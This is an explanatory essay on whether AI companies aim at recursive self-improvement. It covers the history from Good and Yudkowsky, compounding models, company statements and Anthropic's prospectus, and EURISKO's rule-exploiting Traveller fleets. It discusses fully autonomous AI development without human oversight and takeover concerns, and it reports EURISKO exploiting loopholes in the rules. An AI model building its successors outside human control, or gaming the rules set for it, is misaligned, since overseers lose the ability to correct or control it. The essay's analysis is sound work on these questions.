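# Will AI projects actually pursue and build recursive self-improvement?

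## What would it mean to make recursive self-improvement a design goal?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system improves AI systems in a way that also increases the ability to make further improvements. In a simple case, a language model helps its developers find a better training method, and the model they train with that method is more useful for finding the next one. Writers on AI have discussed the idea since the late 1950s, for most of that time as something that might happen once machines became intelligent enough. Several AI companies now say they intend to build it, though people use the phrase to mean quite different things.

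### Good's machine and Yudkowsky's seed

The statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He gave a fuller version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, usually dated to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

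Good's word "unquestionably" is stronger than his premises support. They support the claim that the machine could design some better machine, but leave open how much better it would be and whether the next step would be as easy as the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) singles out Good's sentence and answers that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if progress has to wait for an input that the machines cannot supply, such as computing power or data.

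Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He wanted people to build a machine good at all intellectual work, and better successors would follow as a consequence. A project could therefore follow his advice fully without anyone on it working towards self-improvement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, reversed the order and began with self-improvement. In a message to a mailing list, *Re: seed AI* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he claimed the term "seed AI" as his own and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), from about the same time, proposed a project to build one. The program would start out less intelligent than a human, redesign itself to be more intelligent, and use the added intelligence to do so again until it had passed human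 ability. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that nanotechnology weapons would otherwise come first. A non-profit institute would pay for the prototype, starting with one or two full-time developers.

Recursive self-improvement was recognisably a design goal of Yudkowsky's plan, mainly because it governed the small decisions. The plan began with a new programming language and a debugging tool. Yudkowsky chose these first products for what they would lead to, and remarked that the purpose of such early technologies might become clear only later, when a compiler (a program that translates source code for the machine) would start to optimise itself. After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, he dropped the open-source part of the plan in favour of a private team, and the plan never produced a seed AI.

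### One laboratory, several verdicts

A seed AI is a single program that works on itself, but much recent writing on RSI is about larger systems. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) treats RSI as a property of a whole research system, including the models, the computers, the testing procedures and possibly the human staff.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, AI-assisted research, people set the direction and AI does part of the work of developing the next model. In the strong form, fully autonomous RSI, AI chooses the research, carries it out, judges the results and builds its successor without human direction. People in the field also call this closing the loop. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), says the weak form is arguably already under way, for instance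 where models produce or select training data for their successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) cautions that research assistance alone does not demonstrate the strong form.

A laboratory that claims to have recursive self-improvement (RSI) and a critic who denies it could both be right if they define the term differently. In a hypothetical laboratory, AI agents write nine-tenths of the code, generate some of the training data and run experiments overnight. Each morning, forty researchers read the results, decide which experiments to run next and choose what goes into the next model. This laboratory has RSI on a broad definition, which requires only that a technology contribute to its own improvement. It does not have RSI on the definition that Cunningham and colleagues attribute to Favaro and Clark of Anthropic, which requires that the technology have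 fully automated its own improvement.

Some authors use "weak" and "strong" for a different contrast. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) follows the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who calls RSI weak when a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method, and strong when the system gets better at improving. By that test, the forty researchers hardly matter, and the question is whether the overnight agents are getting better at making agents.

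Some of what is called self-improvement is not recursive self-improvement (RSI). A model that revises a draft answer three times improves the answer but not its own ability. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes this bounded self-refinement, which is already ordinary practice in industry, from open-ended RSI, and criticizes labels like "self-refine" and "self-evolve" for blurring the two.

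A laboratory that wants AI-assisted research can buy or make whatever tools speed up its researchers. To build the autonomous form of recursive self-improvement, it would also have to automate the choice of experiments, even during the years when experienced researchers would still choose better ones than the machine.

### When improvement compounds

Neither form guarantees an explosion. Suppose that a clever idea raises a laboratory's research output by 10 percentage points, measured against where it started. The better models that result bring a second gain, r times as large as the first, and the third gain is r times the second. With r = 0.5 the gains run 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the total is

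10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20 points.

The loop has doubled the value of the original idea, which any laboratory would welcome, but it will add almost nothing more. With r = 1.2, the first four rounds add 10, 12, 14.4 and 17.3 points. The total reaches about 74 points after five rounds and about 260 after ten, and it grows without limit as long as r stays at 1.2. If r is exactly 1, every round adds another 10 points.

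Near the threshold, the two cases are hard to tell apart. After five rounds, r = 0.95 has produced about 45 points and r = 1.05 about 55, even though the first total can never pass 200 and the second grows without limit.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated the same threshold with the first nuclear pile, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. The doubling took minutes because a small share of the neutrons was released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky used the pile to lay out three possibilities for AI: a "fizzle" below 1, a "combustion" slightly above it and an "explosion" far above it.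 He said he was not arguing by analogy.

Burtsev's formula for this number in AI research is R = χa/σ, where a is how strongly an increase in AI capability raises research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and review and reaches the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. With invented figures of a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, R is 0.75 and gains fade. If the laboratory gets better at checking and using what its agents produce, and χ rises to 0.8, R becomes 1.2 and gains grow. If the easy discoveries then run out and σ rises to 3, R falls to 0.8 and the period of self-amplification ends.

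As in the pile, delay limits how fast gains can grow. In Burtsev's model, a gain can multiply by R at most once per development cycle, the time it takes to turn an improvement into a working successor. If R is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, a gain needs almost two years to double, however many experiments the laboratory runs.

Cunningham and colleagues reach a related condition by way of economics. They ask what happens to the pace of discovery when the existing stock of algorithms becomes 1% more efficient, with staff and computing power held fixed. Progress accelerates by itself if

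s + p × q > 1,

where s is the direct effect of past discoveries on the pace of new ones, q is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability, and p is the effect of AI capability on the pace of discovery, all in per cent per 1%. Below 1 progress continues, but its percentage growth rate falls. This is a milder fate than the finite sum in the example above, which counts only the extra gain from one idea and leaves out the ordinary research going on underneath.

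They also estimate where the industry stands, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each additional point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%, and they put the actual gain since coding agents arrived at around 9% per point. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the gain per point has been rising. The estimate is a reason to doubt that the industry has already reached the threshold, but it is a poor basis for judging how far away the threshold is.

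Autonomy and compounding are separate properties, though Good did not distinguish them. An autonomous loop with r = 0.5 peters out. The laboratory with forty researchers could have r = 1.2, because r can exceed 1 with people still involved, as long as their judgement doesn't hold up the work. A developer who announces RSI as a goal might therefore want autonomy, compounding, or both, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. Fast progress doesn't establish compounding either. Burtsev points out that more computing power or more staff can produce rapid improvement with R below 1, while a system that has just crossed the threshold may look quite ordinary.

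### Official goals and operative goals

In 1961 the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose main example was the general hospital, complained that researchers tended to take an organisation's account of its own purposes at face value. He distinguished official goals, the general purposes stated in charters, annual reports and public statements, from operative goals, the ends that an organisation's operating policies show it is actually pursuing. Official goals are deliberately vague, and don't specify how the organisation will choose between different ways of pursuing them or which goal takes priority when two conflict.

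Kerr (1975) gives an example from politics. Almost nobody objects to the official goal "All Americans are entitled to health care." An operative version has to specify where the money will come from, and people begin to object once it does.

Suppose two AI laboratories have charters that promise AI that improves itself. One gives 40% of its experimental computing power to automating research and postpones products that conflict with that work. The other gives 3% to a small team that it reassigns before every product launch. Their official goals are identical, but RSI is an operative goal only at the first. RSI can also be an operative goal without being an official one, as when a company's charter doesn't mention it but the company has an internal deadline for building an automated researcher. Perrow also noticed, in a passage that Quotewise reproduces, that by-products of the official goal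 can become so important to people inside an institution that they turn into unofficial goals. That could happen with a coding tool that a company first made for customers but that its own researchers can no longer do without.

### Four outcomes

Putting the operative goal together with the result gives four outcomes.

| Outcome | Evidence about the aim | Evidence about the result |
|---|---|---|
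| Aimed at and built | Budgets, staffing and internal targets favour automating AI research, even at a cost to other work | Over several generations, each model speeds up work on the next by an amount that extra staff, data and computing power cannot explain |
| Aimed at and not built | The same | Models may improve, but the speed-up vanishes after allowance for those other inputs, or the AI's contributions fail review and never reach the next model |
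| Not aimed at and built | Money and staff went to other ends, such as products for customers, and internal plans contain no target for automating research | The same speed-up from one generation to the next as in the first row |
| Neither | Money and staff went to other ends | No such speed-up, or none beyond what the other inputs explain |

A charter or a speech isn't enough to place a project in any row, though it may be a reason to check the budget. Each project also needs to be classified separately for each form of RSI. If the laboratory with the forty researchers pays for its agents in order to speed up its own research, and they do speed it up, it has aimed at AI-assisted research and built it. For the autonomous form, it belongs in the second row if its plans include a date for doing without the morning meeting, and in the fourth if they don't. A date also makes it possible to check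 whether a plan has succeeded on time. Yudkowsky's plan named 2010, so anyone could check it in 2011, but people running a project without a deadline can say "not yet" indefinitely.

Much of the evidence in the right-hand column is available only inside companies. Cunningham and colleagues would most like companies to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing in their laboratories, how research spending divides between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Without these figures, outsiders can often tell whether a laboratory's models have improved but can seldom tell why.

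Burtsev shows as a general result that a network of laboratories can amplify its own progress even when no member does. A table of single projects would miss this case. For example, suppose that each of two laboratories turns a gain of 10 points into a further 7 of its own, and that published papers and shared tools give its rival another 4. Each laboratory on its own has r = 0.7, so its gains would shrink each round and die out. With the sharing, a gain of 10 at each laboratory leads to a further gain of 11 at each, and the next round is larger again.

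## Which AI projects say they are aiming at it, and how much do such statements show?

Two surveys of AI projects, from 2017 and 2020, do not show how many aimed at self-improvement, because they did not record it as an attribute. In the first, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, looked for projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do as wide a range of tasks as a person. He found 45 and compared them on seven attributes, including size, military connections, work on safety and stated goals. McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 active projects. The recorded goals were mostly broad, such as benefiting humanity or advancing knowledge. At least one project was interested in self-improvement, since the 2017 list includes AERA, an Icelandic project whose designers had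 published a paper on "bounded recursive self-improvement" in 2013.

Anyone repeating the survey now would need to record each project's stated position on RSI. This would take some care, because developers use the term to mean different things and some discuss it without saying they want it.

### Developers that name the closed loop

Elon Musk has come closest to giving a date for fully autonomous self-improvement. In March 2026 he said that at his AI company, xAI, "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" as it improves its Grok models, and that "every successive model is built by the one before it". He added that although the process was not yet fully automated, it might be by the end of 2026, "but not later" than 2027. The Associated Press collected these remarks and those of several competitors in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Los Angeles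 Times, September 2026). Musk's forecast is close to a statement of intent, because he decides what xAI works on.

Several start-ups have made self-improvement their whole business. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) quotes the website of Recursive Superintelligence, which describes its staff as "pioneering safe, self-improving superintelligence". Conitzer also lists Ricursive Intelligence (a different company), Mirendil and Discovery Loop. Richard Socher, the founder of Recursive, told the news site Axios in January 2026 that "AI is code, and AI can code", and that closing that loop "in a correct way" could automate the scientific method (*Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*). He gave no date, and the word "safe" on the website leaves open which decisions people would still make.

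Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, opened an RSI Lab in 2026 and has published more of a plan. The plan begins with models designed from the start to act as agents. These would power an "AI Scientist" that does research from end to end, and that research would yield better models. Sakana reserves the name RSI for the next phase, in which agents "write, benchmark, and verify the code of their own underlying foundation architectures" and so begin an "autonomous self-upgrade cycle". In the last phase, countries and institutions without huge computing clusters would use the same methods to build their own AI. Sakana gives no date for any phase.

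Sakana's plan assumes unusually little computing power. The company wants a self-improvement process that needs few trials, and it presents Japan's modest supply of computing power as a helpful constraint. This aim is more specific than most and easier to prove wrong. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, has said that "data and compute bottlenecks" stand in the way of RSI. If he is right about computing power, Sakana will face that bottleneck before its richer competitors do.

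### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a 2025 livestream that the company aimed to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

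Meeting the March 2028 target would not by itself make AI self-improvement fully automatic, since people could still choose the question that an automated researcher spends a month on and judge the results.

OpenAI is guarded about going further than that. It said in September that RSI could help with alignment (getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions), but that this doesn't mean "rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue". It said that whether to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks", and that it did not yet know how to "safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI". The Los Angeles Times article reports that OpenAI still values RSI as a goal, because an automated AI researcher could also do safety research.

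OpenAI has also written that it sees "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems", a line quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI has therefore used the same term for something that has already begun, something it might choose not to hurry, and something it cannot yet do safely. These statements are compatible if the "early signs" are of AI-assisted research and "full RSI" is the closed loop, but someone who read only one of them would probably misunderstand OpenAI's aim.

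### Anthropic's trend

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, defined RSI strictly, as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". It said that Anthropic was "not there yet" and that RSI was not inevitable, but could arrive sooner than most institutions were ready for.

Much of the essay is a forecast, in which Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls, perhaps because AI's research judgement doesn't improve with more data and computing power, or because chips and electricity run short. They think this unlikely and include it for completeness. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people "continue to set research directions and judge results". In the third, AI does all the work of developing its successors. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has also given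 a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human involvement, according to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*.

The scenarios and the probability are forecasts and don't show what Anthropic wants. But Anthropic builds the models in question, so it can influence the outcome, and the essay's subtitle refers to "our progress toward recursive self-improvement", a phrase that normally implies a goal. The essay alone doesn't settle whether Anthropic intends to achieve recursive self-improvement or only expects that somebody will, so the company's share prospectus, discussed below, is more useful.

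### Developers that aim at something else

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote in a 2025 essay that the company was working towards "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced AI in the service of people. He said it would be "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits", rather than "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". Suleyman was describing the finished system, and a company could use a great deal of automated research to build a system with limits. His description therefore doesn't necessarily reject the autonomous form of recursive self-improvement, although it sounds as if it does.

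Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2026 that Google was looking into models that keep learning "out in the wild" after training. Axios reported this as recursive self-improvement, but a model that learns from its users may get better at their tasks without getting better at making AI. Axios compared the idea to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, but Hassabis warned that the real world is "way messier" than a game. DeepMind researchers discuss recursive self-improvement itself in *From AGI to ASI*, but a research report does not commit the company to building it.

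Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* in July 2025 that the company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and that the improvement was "slow for now, but undeniable". He presented this as an encouraging sign of progress toward his stated aim, a superintelligence for each person to use.

| Developer | Stated aim | Form of RSI | Do people stay in charge? | Date |
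|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Each Grok model builds the next | Autonomous | Less and less, until the process is fully automated | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| Recursive Superintelligence | "Self-improving superintelligence" | Autonomous, to judge by Socher's talk of closing the loop | Unclear beyond the word "safe" | None |
| Sakana AI | Agents that upgrade their own foundation models | Autonomous | The description of the upgrade cycle gives people no task | None |
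| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | AI-assisted at least; "full RSI" is conditional | Yes; going further depends on preserving human control | March 2028 |
| Anthropic | More help from Claude in developing its successors | AI-assisted, though Anthropic keeps the term RSI for the autonomous form | Yes, at present | None |
| Microsoft | "Humanist superintelligence" | None stated | Yes | None |
| Google DeepMind | Models that keep learning after training | Not RSI on its own | Not addressed | None |
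| Meta | "Personal superintelligence" | Self-improvement as a sign of progress | Not addressed | None |

The developers with the most computing power, except xAI, are mostly the vaguest about autonomous recursive self-improvement. The table also groups different kinds of statements as "stated aims", which makes them look more alike than they are. Musk was making a prediction, Socher was recruiting investors, and Suleyman was setting out a philosophy.

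### What a promise does

These statements are what Perrow called official goals, so they are weak evidence of what a company is actually working towards. But a public promise can also change a company's aims, and sociologists have studied how this happens.

In *Promising Technology* (1993), the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described how a technological option becomes a requirement. Researchers say that a technology will be possible, and if funders and colleagues find the claim credible, they set aside money and people for it. The researchers then have to deliver, and competitors who took the claim seriously feel they have to keep up. Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente (2006) drew together a decade of such work in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*. They argued that expectations attract investment, give people roles and coordinate groups that otherwise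 have little to do with each other. They also discussed a finding that people close to the research are often less certain about it than people further away.

The RSI start-ups fit the first half of this account well. When Socher spoke to Axios, he was reportedly raising hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation of around $4 billion, and he said he couldn't share much about the company beyond the quality of its researchers. Investors were being asked to fund a stated goal and the people pursuing it. The technology analyst Michael Spencer observed later in 2026 that the latest huge seed rounds (a start-up's first large fundraising) had gone to companies working on RSI. Sakana's announcement has a different audience. It links the RSI Lab to Japan's national strategy for AI infrastructure, from which the company expects institutional support.

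The binding effect of such statements takes longer to show. A company with "recursive" in its name, and with staff who joined for that reason, would find it awkward to switch to customer-service software, though plenty of start-ups have made stranger changes. For a larger company, the pressure comes more from competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve RSI. If Anthropic believes this, RSI is already a requirement for it in van Lente's sense, and saying so gives its rivals a reason to conclude the same.

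A company's claim to be pursuing recursive self-improvement could be insincere at first and later become accurate, so knowing whether the company means what it says may not be enough to predict what it will do. For example, an executive could announce the goal mainly to impress investors, and their money could then pay for a team that is working on nothing else a year later.

### Is it marketing?

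Some people think the talk of recursive self-improvement is largely promotional. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, found in Anthropic's June essay "a bit of navel-gazing, some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". The essay's timing is one reason for suspicion. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a share offering, and it published the essay three days later. Fortune (2026) remarked that the company was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. Mint asked what market leader would not want its competitors to stop trying to catch up, but concluded that Anthropic's leaders seem sincere.

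Another reason Conitzer doubts the marketing theory is that a company seems unlikely to advertise how much damage its product can do. This is a fair point about hacking, where the harm falls on strangers and the publicity is bad, but it has less force for RSI. A claim that a company's models may soon build their own successors is alarming, but it can also serve as marketing because it tells investors that rivals will find the company very hard to catch.

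Statements from people with no commercial interest in the claim would help. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that both "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had inside experience of both companies, and the accusation doesn't flatter them. But it is one person's summary, it gives no budgets or internal targets, and he wrote it to raise an alarm. It is better evidence of what the companies are aiming at than of how close either is to achieving it.

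Outside critics often provide less independent evidence than they seem to. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told the Associated Press that AI was doing more and more of the research and coming closer to full autonomy. His evidence was a set of charts from Anthropic. When a company and its critics agree about what it is doing, it is worth checking whether the critics have any information that didn't come from the company.

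### The pitch and the prospectus

A share prospectus is a better source than an essay or an interview, mainly because a company is easier to sue over false statements in it. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement misstates an important fact or misleads by leaving one out. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Investors in a private start-up can also sue for fraud, but under the main federal rule they have to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Socher's remark that closing the loop could "basically help humanity" is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

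Anthropic made its registration statement, the Form S-1, public on 26 October 2026 and filed an amended version on 2 November. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* quotes the most relevant passage, which comes from an amended filing. Anthropic wrote that "each version of Claude is used to help build the next". It added that it believes the computing power it devotes to internal use "compounds these gains", continuously speeding up development and strengthening its lead over competitors.

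In that passage, Anthropic states as fact that Claude helps to build the next Claude, and it could be liable if this were false. It presents the claim that the gains compound as a belief. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a company is not liable for an opinion in a registration statement merely because the opinion turns out to be wrong. The company can be liable only if it didn't really hold the opinion, included a false fact in it, or left out facts about its basis that make it misleading. So the filing is good evidence that Anthropic practises AI-assisted research, and decent evidence that its leaders think the gains compound. It doesn't establish that they are right, and "compounds" here need not mean that r is above 1, since each gain still leads to another when r = 0.5.

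Anthropic also stated an intention, writing that its safety work would allow it to get much more help from Claude with AI development than it does now, and to do so responsibly. The company disclosed that the value of its internal use of Claude had exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding share-based pay, since April 2026. That value somewhat overstates the resources going into AI development, because Anthropic calculated it at customer prices, which may be well above the cost of the computing, and included use by sales and operations staff as well as researchers. Still, the usage is a commitment of resources, which is the kind of evidence that distinguishes a goal a company acts on from one it only states.

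Mowshowitz goes further, writing that the "core business plan is 'closing the loop' aka recursive self-improvement". Anthropic also uses the phrase "closing the loop", in its June essay, for a future in which agents build and train models themselves. The amended filing is more cautious. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, Anthropic stated that it does not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and create new frontier models fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight or understanding. Mowshowitz was writing about the first version on 28 October, before the amendment. His reading is plausible as an account of where the plan leads if each model takes over more of the work, but Anthropic has committed itself to investors only to the weak form of recursive self-improvement, not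 the strong form he describes. He could still be proved right, because Anthropic's statement covers only what it "currently" expects.

Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investment newsletter, notes that Anthropic describes its market as knowledge work, which the company values at more than $40 trillion a year worldwide. Anthropic says its near-term opportunity is to make knowledge workers more productive. On this account, customers pay for Claude to do office work, and faster AI research is how Anthropic keeps Claude ahead of the alternatives. The newsletter concludes that Anthropic is betting everything on superintelligence, and cites $895 billion in spending commitments through 2045. But data centres can serve paying customers as well as train Claude's successors, so the size of the commitments doesn't show what the spending is for.

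Warnings in a prospectus protect a company against lawsuits, so companies include a great many of them, which makes each one less informative. The risk section of Anthropic's filing runs to about 94 pages, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes one warning, that "our increasing use of AI systems to accelerate our own research and development" may cause capabilities to outrun safety work. That it "may" do so is weak evidence, because lawyers would probably have wanted the warning whatever the engineers thought. The quoted clause is more informative, because in it the company takes for granted that it is increasingly using AI to speed up its own research.

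None of the other developers' statements in the table comes from a document of this kind, so the comparison between companies is uneven. Anthropic's aim looks more modest than Musk's or Socher's partly because Anthropic was writing under legal constraint, while Musk and Socher were speaking.

### A label as loose as AGI?

For years companies have announced that they were building AGI while disagreeing about what it was. *RSI Is the New AGI* argues that "recursive self-improvement" is now used just as loosely. It says that agents which carry out engineers' requests are a long way from agents that manage the whole process of improving AI, and that companies have rushed to use the phrase since Anthropic's essay made it popular. The article is not neutral, since it also attacks the idea of a pause in AI research and calls the fears behind it "at best unrealistic and at worst self-serving". But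 its complaint about the term doesn't depend on that view and is easy to support.

Axios applied the term RSI to models that learn after training. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that a kind of RSI has been going on for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the next. Business Standard, reporting on the prospectus, explains RSI as AI systems that "contribute to" more advanced versions of themselves, though a contribution isn't enough under the definition in Anthropic's own essay. Nearly every developer already has RSI by the loosest of these definitions, but no developer has it by the strictest.

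Specialists also have trouble defining RSI. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with RSI. The participants soon realised that they had to decide what counted as RSI. They asked whether it still counted if people were needed for some of the steps, or if the AI did everything except supply more hardware or approve its own proposals. Their conditions ranged from fixing weaknesses in cybersecurity to making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the deeper disagreement was over what would happen if RSI took off, which a tighter definition would not have settled.

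Some developers have given dates and measures, so their targets are arguably not loose. OpenAI's target for a research intern is fairly specific, because the company said what the system should do and roughly how long a skilled person would need for the same task. Its target for March 2028 has a firm date, but OpenAI has set no comparable threshold for a "true automated AI researcher" and would itself decide whether a given system qualified. Musk's target of "fully automated" is a demanding standard that an auditor could in principle check by counting the decisions that people still make, but nobody outside xAI is in a position to count them.

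Clark's forecast also has a date, but it gives a probability of 60%, which no single outcome can refute. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development. Claude counts as leading when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. The company has not said what percentage it is aiming for, and even at 100% people would still be supervising.

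A target that nobody could reinterpret afterwards would have to be more specific. For example, a developer might promise that by March 2028 a system with a fixed amount of computing power will train a model that beats its predecessor on tests chosen by outsiders, without an employee choosing any of the experiments. To cover recursion, the developer would also have to promise that the new model could do the same again, faster or for less money. No developer in the table has promised that much in the statements quoted here.

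## What did earlier projects that aimed at self-improving machines build?

Three projects that aimed at a self-improving machine before the current companies did have had time to succeed or fail. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began work on a program called EURISKO in 1976. The Singularity Institute set out in 2000 to build Yudkowsky's seed AI. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, of the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, published the design of the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only when a mathematical proof justified the change. None of these projects set off lasting self-improvement, but some got much further than others. EURISKO ran for thousands of hours and won two national tournaments, while the Singularity Institute never wrote a seed AI.

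### Rules that rewrite rules

Lenat began EURISKO as a repair to AM, a program he had written for his doctorate. AM started from the basic ideas of set theory and used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for new mathematical concepts. Under one heuristic, if some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, AM should define the overlap as a new concept. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) traces AM's discovery of prime numbers to this rule. Some factorisations were pairs, so AM defined the set of those pairs and looked at which numbers factored into it. Another rule restricted addition to the primes, and from the results AM proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

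AM's progress then slowed because its heuristics did not suit the new fields it had opened up, and it had no way to find better ones. Lenat tried to fix this by making heuristics another subject for the program to study. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown recall that this had seemed straightforward but turned out to be much harder than anyone had realised.

*EURISKO* (1983), Lenat's main paper on the program, explains that the program stored everything in one format. Each concept was a record with named slots. The record for an energy gun in a war game, for instance, had a slot for the gun's worth, from 0 to 1,000, and pointed to another record with the gun's chances of hitting at each range. A heuristic was also a record, with slots for when it might be relevant, when it was truly relevant and what to do then. Because heuristics worked on records, one heuristic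 could test, copy or change another.

In an example Lenat gives, one of EURISKO's heuristics was to generalise anything used often and successfully, and this applied to another heuristic, H12. H12's first test of relevance required several conditions to hold together, so EURISKO replaced the AND between them with OR. The new version came up as possibly relevant far more often than H12, but it was truly relevant no more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic. EURISKO gave each new rule only some chance of being followed while it recorded how they performed, and it eventually kept the AND/OR rule and a variant of another. This was recursive self-improvement on a very small scale, because the program had learned something about making rules and stored it where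 it would affect the rules it made next.

It took Lenat about six years to get that far. In the early versions, heuristics that modified other heuristics nearly always produced rubbish, and he eventually worked out why AM had avoided this problem. AM defined its concepts in short pieces of Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics, so a small random change to a definition often gave another sensible definition. If AM replaced "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets, it got a list of lists. The early heuristics had two slots, IF and THEN, and some of these held more than a page of code. A random change to a page of code usually breaks it. Lenat's group split the two slots into dozens of specialised ones until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3, and then the changes began to work. EURISKO later proposed some new kinds of slot itself, but its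 ability to improve increased most when people redesigned it.

### The Traveller fleets

EURISKO's best-known success came in Trillion Credit Squadron, a tournament version of the science-fiction game *Traveller*. Each player spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat typed in 146 records to describe the game. EURISKO then designed fleets, simulated battles between them, proposed rules to explain why the winner had won, and used those rules to guide the next designs. The journalist George Johnson reported about 10,000 battles. Lenat reported 1,300 hours of computing, which would average just under eight minutes a battle, within the range of 2 to 30 minutes he gave.

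Nobody connected with EURISKO had played the game before the 1981 tournament. Most players brought about twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical first exchange of fire it lost 15 ships and sank 5, which left 81 against 15. After five exchanges the opposing fleet had no ships left. EURISKO's fleet also included one tiny, agile ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. EURISKO had found this design by accident, when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a hopeless fleet. In the final, Lenat pointed out to his opponent that if the battle went badly he could leave this ship in the front line, repair all the others and start again. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

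The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 EURISKO won again, with a fleet mostly of fast ships without armour. Many of its old designs were now illegal or useless, but most of its general rules of thumb about the game still held. One was to choose a solution that was nearly, but not quite, extreme, and it quickly led to a ship with practically no defences that filled a key role in the new fleet. This is some of the best evidence that what EURISKO learned about design in one year helped it in the next.

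Many of the tactics EURISKO found exploited loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on them, so the first hit still left enough crew. Lenat admitted that little of this would apply to real navies, but his aim was to win the tournament. He thought the program did well partly because it had no common sense to steer it towards the designs people expected.

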